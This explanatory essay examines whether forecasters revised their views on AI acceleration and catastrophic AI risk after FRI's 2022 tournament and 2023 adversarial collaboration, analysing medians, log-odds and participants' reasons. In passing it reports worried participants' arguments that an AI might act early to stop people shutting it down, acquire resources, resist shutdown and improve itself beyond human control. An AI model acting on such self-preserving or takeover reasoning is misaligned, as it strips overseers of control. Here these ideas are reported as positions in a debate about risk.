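# Do forecasters change their minds about AI acceleration after discussing it?

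## The questions, the forecasters and what would count as convergence

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about how fast it will advance. Some expect AI acceleration, a marked rise in the rate of AI progress or in economic growth because of AI, within a few decades or sooner. Others expect AI to spread through the economy at about the pace of earlier technologies. People also disagree about whether very capable AI could end or cripple human civilization. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how people make predictions, has run projects in which people on different sides of these disputes write down probabilities before and after arguing with each other.

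Forecasters barely change their probabilities after discussion. In a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, specialists and skilled generalists exchanged arguments, with incentives to share their best ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side materially changed the other's views. FRI then tried a smaller and more intensive format in April and May 2023, in which 22 people read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) again found little change.

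Many observers had hoped that the forecasters would come to agree. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the reasoning behind the 2022 event. If subject experts and people who are good at prediction discussed the questions and were paid for accuracy, they should settle on good numbers. Whether their failure to agree is surprising depends on who they were, what the organizers asked them, and how one measures a change of mind.

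### Two kinds of forecaster

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as Greece leaving the eurozone by a certain date. Each year the team named the top 2% of these volunteers superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A superforecaster is thus someone with a top record in tournaments about short-run world events.

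That record is the reason to trust them. They earned it on questions that had definite answers, under a scoring rule that penalized both underconfidence and overconfidence. It is less clear whether their skill extends to long-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical questions zero to two years ahead, and that in one large comparison the average question stayed open for 214 days. A question about the year 2100 stays open more than a hundred times as long, and nobody has yet measured how much of the skill remains over that period.

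In these studies, a domain expert is someone the organizers recruit for knowledge of AI or of the risk in question, regardless of forecasting record. Experts follow the technical work and can tell important results from publicity. But people often enter a field because they already think it matters, and those who think AI is harmless have little reason to study its dangers. The average opinion among experts on AI risk therefore reflects who joined the field as well as what they learned there.

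The studies also recruited their experts differently. Those in the 2022 tournament included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks who study threats to humanity. The 2023 project looked for people who were worried about AI and could explain why, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded it. It set eleven of these "concerned" participants against eleven "skeptics". These labels do not match the division between experts and superforecasters exactly, because two of the skeptics were domain experts and several of the concerned participants had strong public forecasting records.

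Some of the 2022 questions now have answers, which allows a first check on which group was more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions. On these, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

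This counts in the experts' favor, but less than four independent results would, because all four reflect the same surprise about language models. It is also little evidence about who is right on catastrophic risk, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of long-run risk. Neither group yet has a forecasting record that should make the other defer on catastrophic risk, where they disagree most.

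### Three questions that people run together

"How worried are you about fast AI?" can mean at least three things.

The first question is how quickly AI research itself will speed up. If AI systems do much of the work of designing better AI systems, each improvement could speed up the next. Writers on the subject call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it would last months, years or decades.

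A second question is about economic growth. World output has grown at about 3% a year in recent decades. The 2023 project set its threshold for transformative growth at more than 15% in a single year. An economy that kept growing at 15% a year would double in about five years.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend heavily on the exact wording of the question. The 2023 project asked for the probability that AI causes an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This included human extinction, as well as a collapse in which, starting before 2100, world output stayed under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years. The 2022 tournament asked separately about extinction and about a lesser catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert there gave 3% for extinction by AI and 12% for the lesser catastrophe;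 the median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. Comparing an extinction figure from one study with a catastrophe figure from another can therefore show agreement or disagreement that results only from the different definitions.

A high forecast on one of the three questions does not imply a high forecast on the others. AI research might speed up a great deal while the economy follows slowly, because factories take time to build and firms take time to reorganize. Some of the 2023 skeptics argued similarly that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones. Explosive growth might also happen without harming anyone, and a person can be sure that powerful AI is coming while thinking extinction very unlikely. In the 2023 project, both groups thought it likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically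 relevant domains (the skeptics' median was 90%, the concerned group's 88%), yet at the end of the project the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was more than a hundred times that of the skeptics.

The groups could still disagree about speed, because a person who expects such systems in 2035 can give the same 90% probability of their arrival by 2100 as one who expects them in 2090. When the organizers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the groups' median answers were 2045 and 2450.

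Studies that record forecasts before and after discussion have measured catastrophe far more often than research speed or growth. The 2023 organizers did ask about transformative growth at the start, but their main comparison concerns existential catastrophe. Much of what can be said about whether discussion changes minds on AI acceleration is therefore inferred from forecasts of catastrophe, and the inference could fail. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with slow feedback on accuracy. A forecast of economic growth or of a benchmark score can be checked much sooner than a forecast of extinction by 2100. People may hold such forecasts more loosely for that reason, or may have thought about them less, and the existing data do not show which.

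### Reading a group's forecast

Most of these studies report the median, which is the middle forecast when a group's forecasts are ranked from lowest to highest. It is preferred to the mean, the ordinary average, because a few large numbers can raise a mean a lot. At the start of the 2023 project, the skeptics' forecasts of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%. Their median was 0.1%, but the few highest answers raised their mean to 0.54%. The choice of measure can also affect whether a group's forecast appears to rise or fall. Between the first round and the last, the skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. A median can also stay steady while individual forecasters move in opposite directions.

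Some of the numbers in this literature are conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is the probability that a person gives to one event on the supposition that another has happened. The 2023 organizers, for instance, had participants suppose that some development had occurred by 2030 and then state their probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. Such numbers have to fit together. If U is the catastrophe and C the earlier development, then

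P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned forecaster who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and considers a development with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%; if it does not, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is her original 25%. It is useful to know how she expects to react, but she has not yet changed her mind, and people may react differently than they expect once they know the outcome.

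### Two ways to measure a gap

Convergence is a narrowing of the gap between two groups' forecasts. One way to measure the gap is to subtract one probability from the other, which gives an answer in percentage points. Another is to convert each probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), and subtract those. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a worried forecaster begins at 20% and a skeptical one begins at 0.1%. The table shows two ways their discussion might end.

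| | Worried forecaster | Skeptical forecaster | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 5.5 |
| After: the skeptic goes up | 15% | 0.2% | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| After: the skeptic goes down | 15% | 0.05% | 14.95 | 5.9 |

Suppose the worried forecaster drops from 20% to 15% and the skeptic rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The gap between them narrows in both percentage points and log-odds. The worried forecaster accounts for 5 of the 5.1 percentage points of movement, but the skeptic accounts for about two thirds of the movement in log-odds, because she doubled her estimate while he cut his by a quarter. If the skeptic instead drops to 0.05%, the gap still narrows by about 5 percentage points but widens in log-odds.

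The argument for log-odds is that they measure how strongly forecasters respond to evidence. Suppose both forecasters learn something that they agree is twice as likely to turn up in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. By the rules of probability, each should double their odds of catastrophe. The skeptic goes from 0.1% to about 0.2%, and the worried forecaster goes from 20% to about 33%. Both have moved by the same amount in log-odds, but the skeptic has moved by only 0.1 percentage points and the worried forecaster by 13. A study that measures only percentage points will therefore tend to find that people with very low forecasts barely change their minds.

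Log-odds have a weakness at the bottom of the scale. A forecaster who goes from 0.0000001% to 0.0001% moves 6.9 units, more than the distance between 0.1% and 20%. Probably no one can tell those two tiny numbers apart by judgment, so the change may only be a different way of writing "almost certainly not". Percentage points also track what a policymaker cares about, since the expected number of deaths rises in proportion to the probability. For judging whether people respond to each other's arguments, log-odds are the better measure down to perhaps 0.1%, and below that neither measure deserves much weight.

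### What can move a forecast between two rounds

Suppose that a gap does narrow. Discussion may have done it, but other things happen between a first round of forecasts and a second.

- The other side's arguments. This is the influence that the studies set out to find.
- Sight of the other side's numbers. A skeptic who learns that eleven well-informed people put the risk near 25% may edge upward out of modesty, without having heard a single reason.
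- News. The 2023 project began just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, while governments and the public were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response as their reason.
- Longer thought. People who return to a hard question for weeks notice things that they missed at first. One of the six came down after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans arose. Another shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it.
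- Changes in who answers. If five people forecast 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, their median is 5%. If the two lowest then drop out, the median becomes 20%, though nobody has changed their mind.

Plain error belongs here too: one skeptic in 2023 raised a forecast only to correct a typing mistake.

A study that compares the same groups before and after discussion, with no control group, cannot separate these influences. A small net change also doesn't show that the arguments were weak. A skeptic might raise her estimate because she found the case for danger more convincing than she expected, then lower it the next day after reading that governments are preparing to regulate, leaving her two recorded forecasts identical.

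To separate the influences, organizers could randomly assign forecasters to three groups: one that answers the same questions twice with no contact, one that sees the other side's numbers without any reasons, and one that argues with the other side. Changes in the first group would show the combined effect of news and longer thought. Any additional change in the second group would show the effect of seeing the numbers, and any change beyond that in the third would show the effect of the arguments. Comparing only people who answered both times would deal with dropouts, but the remaining sample would be less representative of the original one.

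All 22 participants in the 2023 project joined the exchange, so the organizers relied on asking people why they had changed their views. Such answers help, but people are often unsure whether they have changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with an opponent, under agreed rules, to settle a dispute between them. About 34% said their beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

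## The 2022 tournament: four months of discussion between experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from mid-June to 31 October 2022. FRI asked 169 people how likely AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it. It also asked them to forecast dozens of nearer-term, more measurable outcomes. One participant counted 59 questions. Many of these asked about several dates, which is presumably how FRI later reached its total of 172.

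The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The organizers list the experts as 32 specialists in AI, 15 people who study long-run risks in general, 12 each in biological and nuclear risk, and 9 in climate. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with FRI in a series of posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI catastrophe.

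FRI recruited its experts by contacting existential-risk organizations, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, so many experts arrived with views they had already thought through.

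### Four stages and the rewards for taking part

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters and experts, discussed the questions on a forum and revised their forecasts. The two groups exchanged arguments in the third stage and made their final forecasts in the fourth. Each team wrote "rationales", which summarized its members' arguments about a question.

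In their rationales, forecasters who doubted that AI would cause extinction wrote that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Worried forecasters listed possible means, such as engineered disease, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI might act early to stop people from shutting it down, and that it might need to succeed only once. One team said its members disagreed about AI timelines because they relied on different evidence. Those who expected advanced AI soon were projecting from the models of the past year or two, while the others looked back over some 75 years of AI research and its failed predictions.

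FRI could reward accuracy on the short-run questions by waiting for the answers, but waiting was impractical for questions about 2100, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions came. The hope is that studying a question closely enough to predict other careful forecasters' answers will also improve people's thinking about it. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are more accurate over short periods, but it is unclear whether this holds over long ones.

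The tournament rewarded persuasion with separate prizes for good rationales. Philip Tetlock's research team told applicants in the recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on the persuasiveness of their reasoning as well as on accuracy.

These rewards gave forecasters good reason to listen to each other but no financial reason to agree. A superforecaster who learned exactly how worried the experts were could raise her score by predicting that they would say 3%, while leaving her own forecast at 0.4%. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts' forecasts, and Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing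 forecasts together.

Some readers suspected that bad incentives had pushed the risk estimates down. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubted it, partly because survival to 2100 would barely distinguish a forecast of 3% from one of 0.4%. A forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance gave survival 99.62%, which is only 1.03 times the 97% implied by a 3% forecast. Forecasters therefore had little to gain by shading their answers in either direction.

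### Where the risk forecasts ended up

The table shows the final median forecasts for 2030 and 2050 beside those given earlier for 2100. As before, catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity. FRI counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

| AI causes | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
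| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the working paper on the tournament, reported "minimal convergence" over its course, with the widest disagreement on AI. Hadshar's posts on the AI results give only final medians, so they don't show whether the little movement there was came while each group talked among itself or after the groups had met. Only movement after they met could reflect the other side's arguments.

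A second set of answers allows a rough before-and-after comparison. FRI asked participants at the start, and again in a survey after the tournament, how they would divide money and researchers among the risks. Both times, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters gave AI the largest share at the start but ranked it second to nuclear weapons afterwards. If four months of discussion with worried experts changed the superforecasters' priorities at all, it unexpectedly moved them away from AI, though a small change in the shares can change the ranking.

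Individual forecasts also varied widely. The median superforecaster gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by 2030, but in the first stage at least one superforecaster gave it 21.9%, and at every stage at least one gave it zero. A forecast of zero has no log-odds, and no argument or evidence could change the mind of someone who meant it literally.

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe is smaller for later dates. We would expect this if they disagreed partly about timing, since someone who thinks dangerous AI will come late will give an especially low forecast for 2030. Timing cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the AI experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is still about six times the superforecasters'.

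FRI tested this more directly in the follow-up survey, which asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor or change the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. In the tournament, the same superforecasters had given a median of 0.225% for extinction by AI, and the same AI experts 2%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' in the tournament and six times in the survey, so agreement about when AGI arrives would have closed only a small part of the gap.

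The true effect may be even smaller. As Hadshar quotes it, the survey question asked for the probability of human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%. Some of their apparent jump from 0.225% may therefore come from the broader question rather than from supposing that AGI exists.

### Forecasts of growth, AGI and computing

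FRI asked far fewer people about AI acceleration than about risk. The medians below come from Hadshar's post on timelines and her comparison of the forecasts with a model of AI progress. Neither gives medians for the earlier stages, so there is no published measure of how forecasts on these questions changed during the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
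| Transformative growth (above 15% in some year) by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year in which "advanced AI" arrives | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Spending on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 | $35 million | $60 million | not given |

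The organizers would count AGI as existing if Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of very capable AI, said it did. "Advanced AI" meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. Forecasters were very unsure of the date. The superforecasters' 5th-to-95th percentile range was 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2029 to 2097.

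The superforecasters and the AI experts both thought AGI was likely by 2100. They disagreed much more about its effect on the economy. Their forecasts differed by 2.5 in log-odds on transformative growth, 2.1 on extinction by 2100 and 0.8 on AGI by 2100. This suggests that they disagreed about growth roughly as much as about extinction. The evidence is thin, though, because 34 superforecasters answered the growth question and the AI experts' 25% forecast is the median of five people.

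In the follow-up survey, FRI asked many more people the growth question. Superforecasters gave 3%, almost the same as before. The AI experts' median fell from 25% among the five who answered in the tournament to 5% among the 23 who answered in the survey. The fall may mean only that the five who chose to forecast growth in the tournament expected more of it than their colleagues did. FRI also offered no rewards for accuracy in the survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, on 30 November.

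Comparing the growth numbers with answers to another question in the survey casts more doubt on them. FRI also asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the same event as in the growth question, but the deadline was earlier.

| Growth above 15% in some year | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, under the name "transformative AI" | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
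| By 2100, without the name | 3% | 10% | 5% |

An event cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. If every respondent had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too, so some people must have contradicted themselves. The phrase "transformative AI" probably made respondents think of a vivid story about automation, while the plain question about output made them think of the past century of 3% growth. The AI experts' median was three times as high for the condition that was harder to meet. The forecasts were so sensitive to wording that they could not have shown whether discussion had moved anyone by a few percentage points.

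Participants also forecast two factors in AI progress, spending and efficiency. Hadshar compared their answers with projections that Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, made in 2023 by extending past trends.

| Growth per year | Superforecasters | All experts | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Efficiency of training (factor) | 1.2–1.6 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.6–4.5 |

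The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Epoch's cover 80% of the probability and the forecasters' cover 90%, and because Epoch had research that did not exist in 2022. For the efficiency question, the forecasters estimated how much less computing a program would need to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By May 2019 researchers had cut the requirement by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Even the high end of the experts' forecasts therefore implied at most that the old trend would continue.

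The teams gave several reasons for expecting a slowdown: such fast efficiency gains usually slow down, Meta and Google were cutting costs, developers were running short of training text, and companies might soon tire of paying researchers to show off. But in 2023, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, already well above the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 and slightly above the experts'.

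Hadshar tested whether superforecasters doubted rapid change because they expected the inputs to AI training to grow slowly. The test put the forecasts into Epoch's model, which estimates when AI will have had enough training to do economically transformative work. The model gave a 53% chance by 2070 with the superforecasters' forecasts and 65% with the experts'. When asked directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters had said about 4% and the experts 16%. Some of the difference between the model's results and the direct answers comes from definitions, since the model estimates when AI could do the work, while the survey asked about economic growth. But the superforecasters gave even AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Most of their doubt must have been about whether more computing power would produce capable AI, or whether capable AI would transform the economy,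 so better data on computing trends would probably not have changed their forecasts much.

The organizers did not ask about takeoff or when AI would greatly exceed human ability. Some team members still argued in writing that AI systems might improve themselves and advance very suddenly, and that humans would then struggle to stay in control. Since nobody had to give a numerical forecast for that claim, the tournament cannot show whether it persuaded anyone.

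### What participants and readers thought had gone wrong

*Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is an account by Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organizers had spread the persuasion over too many questions. They assigned each participant at least 15 to concentrate on and encouraged people to look at more. He would have dropped most of them and argued about a few cruxes, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

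The response counts partly support his claim. Nearly everyone answered the question about AI extinction, but fewer than half of the superforecasters and only five of the 32 AI experts answered the one about transformative growth, and only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI. Many participants could therefore have debated these questions with no AI specialist in the thread.

McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and FRI says its sample included well-published AI researchers, so his complaint may not apply to the whole tournament. It is still relevant to the lack of convergence, because a superforecaster has little reason to defer to an expert who seems to know no more than she does.

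In McCluskey's account, many superforecasters took the recent progress in AI for another round of hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought otherwise, and he had no case ready for them. His main success was with a man who could not see how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who put causal reasoning into mathematical form, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the man had several similar doubts that never came up, in which case resolving one would barely have changed his forecast.

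The groups gave nearly the same forecasts on three questions about how well AI would do by 2030 on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Because they still disagreed about AI's course over the century, McCluskey also reasoned that they must disagree about what the scores mean, with one side seeing programs tuned to narrow tasks and the other seeing signs of general intelligence. More argument about how fast the scores would rise could not have settled that disagreement.

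Other participants blamed fatigue, recalling that the work took a great deal of effort and that they lost motivation. The exchange between superforecasters and experts, the part meant to change minds, came after months of work, when participants had the least energy left for it. The organizers also no longer required them to post on the forum, as they had in the first team stage. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The final medians on AI risk nonetheless cover 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, so either the dropouts had left before FRI counted its 169 participants, or the medians include forecasts from people who had stopped revising them.

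Damien Laird, another participant, questioned the format. He had often changed his mind in conversation but could not recall ever doing so in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament, he wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind a disagreement. He acknowledged that calls would have been hard to arrange for so many people and much harder for the researchers to analyze.

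The tournament may also have come too early, since it closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. Astral Codex Ten noted that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. A similar rise would have taken the superforecasters from about 2% to 5%, still less than half of what the AI experts had said before ChatGPT. When FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

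Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real and not a product of bad incentives or careless forecasters. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25%, though he had exchanged no arguments with anyone in the tournament. He lowered it because of the forecasts alone, and by less than he otherwise would have, because McCluskey's report of the reasoning behind them contained arguments he had already found unconvincing.

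Most of these complaints can be tested. If scattered attention, typed comments or the tournament's timing had kept the groups apart, FRI's smaller, more intensive 2023 project should have brought the two sides closer.

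## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between concerned experts and skeptical forecasters

FRI designed its 2023 project partly to find out whether complaints like these were right. The project's main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and it ran from 1 April to 31 May. A journal version of the report by Rosenberg and colleagues appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists it under the title "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

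### Who took part and what they did

All eleven skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants with good rationales and a collaborative manner. They had already spent months in contact with worried experts and still thought extinction unlikely. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. FRI expected each of them to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance, though at least one started at 4%. Because FRI picked people for disagreeing, the initial gap between the two groups doesn't show how far experts and forecasters disagree in general.

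FRI gave the skeptics more preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century", a series of essays on how advanced AI could transform the world within decades, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

The skeptics also worked longer than the concerned participants, with a median of 80 hours compared with 31. FRI asked everyone for three to ten hours a week and paid hourly for up to ten, so 80 hours was the most it would pay for over eight weeks. The project was therefore a stronger test of whether more exposure to the case for concern would move skeptics than of whether skeptical arguments would move the concerned participants.

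Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-on-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, roughly three per participant, and a few more had no moderator. With eleven people on each side there were 121 possible pairs, so most pairs never had a call.

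Participants spent much of their time proposing cruxes and forecasting them. This fits the usual purpose of an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides learn to describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what data should bring them closer. Normally they then collect the data, but most of the questions agreed on here would not resolve until 2030. For eight weeks, participants had only each other's arguments and the news to go on. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that scholars rarely abandon their original theory even after running studies with an opponent, though many come away with a more nuanced view of the problem, so large changes of mind in two months with no new studies would have been surprising.

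### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives each group's forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the beginning and the end.

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

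Rosenberg and colleagues call this "mild convergence". The medians started at 25% and 0.10% and ended at 20% and 0.12%, so the gap between them fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by about 20%. In log-odds, the gap fell from 5.81 to 5.34, or by about 8%.

The concerned group accounted for 5 of the 5.02 percentage points that the two groups moved in total. Its share was about three fifths in log-odds, because the skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% was a relative increase of 20%.

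Even the 8% depends on using medians. The concerned group's mean forecast was 53 times the skeptics' mean at the start and 52 times at the end, so by that measure the groups hardly converged. With eleven people in a group, the median is also the sixth-highest forecast, so one person near the middle who rounds differently can shift it from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Individual forecasts changed more than the medians did. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, none raised them, and five did not change them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change, and one raised theirs to correct a typing error. The skeptics revised their forecasts more often than the concerned group did, but their changes largely cancelled out.

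The skeptic with the lowest initial forecast appears to have changed the most, but as explained earlier, changes between numbers this small deserve little weight. This person started at 0.0000001% and must have ended at 0.0001% or higher, at least a thousandfold increase. If FRI had averaged the log-odds of all eleven skeptics, this change alone would have raised the average by at least 0.63, more than the gap between the medians narrowed.

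In the results chapters, Rosenberg and colleagues give only one median probability per group for transformative growth before 2070, 43% for the concerned group and 2% for the skeptics. They give no earlier or later figures there for comparison, and the before-and-after comparison above covers only catastrophe.

### Why the concerned group came down

The six concerned participants who changed their forecasts all moved in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, that would happen about one time in 32, so they were probably reacting to something they had in common. It could have been the skeptics' arguments, which all six heard, or the news, which was unusually eventful that spring.

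Half of them gave the policy response to AI as their reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to AI risk had grown and leading figures in the field had signed a statement about it. These changes made a slowdown or international coordination look more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after reconsidering regulation and concluding that at least the United States and the European Union would probably pass some that helped.

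These three reductions add up to 38 percentage points. The concerned group's mean fell by 4.6 points, which is a total of about 51 points across its eleven members. About three quarters of the group's movement therefore came from people who cited policy, and most of that came from one person. The other three reductions together lowered the mean by just over one point, and one of those three participants gave no reason.

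The skeptics' arguments may still have accounted for some of the three quarters. One of their main points was that humans would notice dangerous AI and respond. Blake (FRI gave all participants aliases) told a concerned participant on a call that looking only at the technology left out politics and regulation. The person who went from 21% to 18% admitted that the original estimate had mostly left out regulation. Someone who had spent weeks hearing that society would react, and then saw governments begin to react, might reasonably name the governments as the reason for changing their estimate, even though the earlier argument may have made the news more persuasive.

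Because FRI had no control group, the stated reasons cannot show how far the concerned participants would have come down without any discussion.

### Could each side state the other's case?

Some readers of the tournament results had suspected that the superforecasters never absorbed the arguments for AI risk, or that experts spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics. FRI surveyed participants at the end of the project to check this. It asked them for the three best arguments each side had made, then compared each group's account of its own arguments with the other group's account of them.

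The skeptics' own case had six main parts:

- Extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time.
- Killing everyone is very hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples.
- There is too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm people on a large scale.
- Humans will probably learn to control AI.
- 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous.

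The concerned participants' summaries covered the first three points and a version of the fifth, that humans could stop dangerous AI as they had controlled other dangerous technologies. The summaries gave less prominence to the other two points, though some individuals mentioned them. Yael thought an AI might have no reason to kill everybody, and Quentin said the skeptics' most interesting point was the delay in fitting AI into the economy.

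The concerned group argued that AI progress is fast, that past frequencies are a poor guide to something so new, and that competition will push developers to be careless. They also said that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Many believed in instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. The skeptics reproduced all of these points. Blake did so in the voice of a concerned participant annoyed by the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

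The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the argument that group had put first, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader pointed this out in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post. The omission casts some doubt on the claim that the two groups understood each other, because the missing argument is the reverse of the skeptics' own first argument. A skeptic who knows that the concerned group considers alignment difficult, but not that it sees survival as the outcome that needs explaining, has missed part of why the group is so worried. The skeptics also added an argument that the concerned group stressed much less, that even an unlikely danger calls for great caution when the possible harm is so large.

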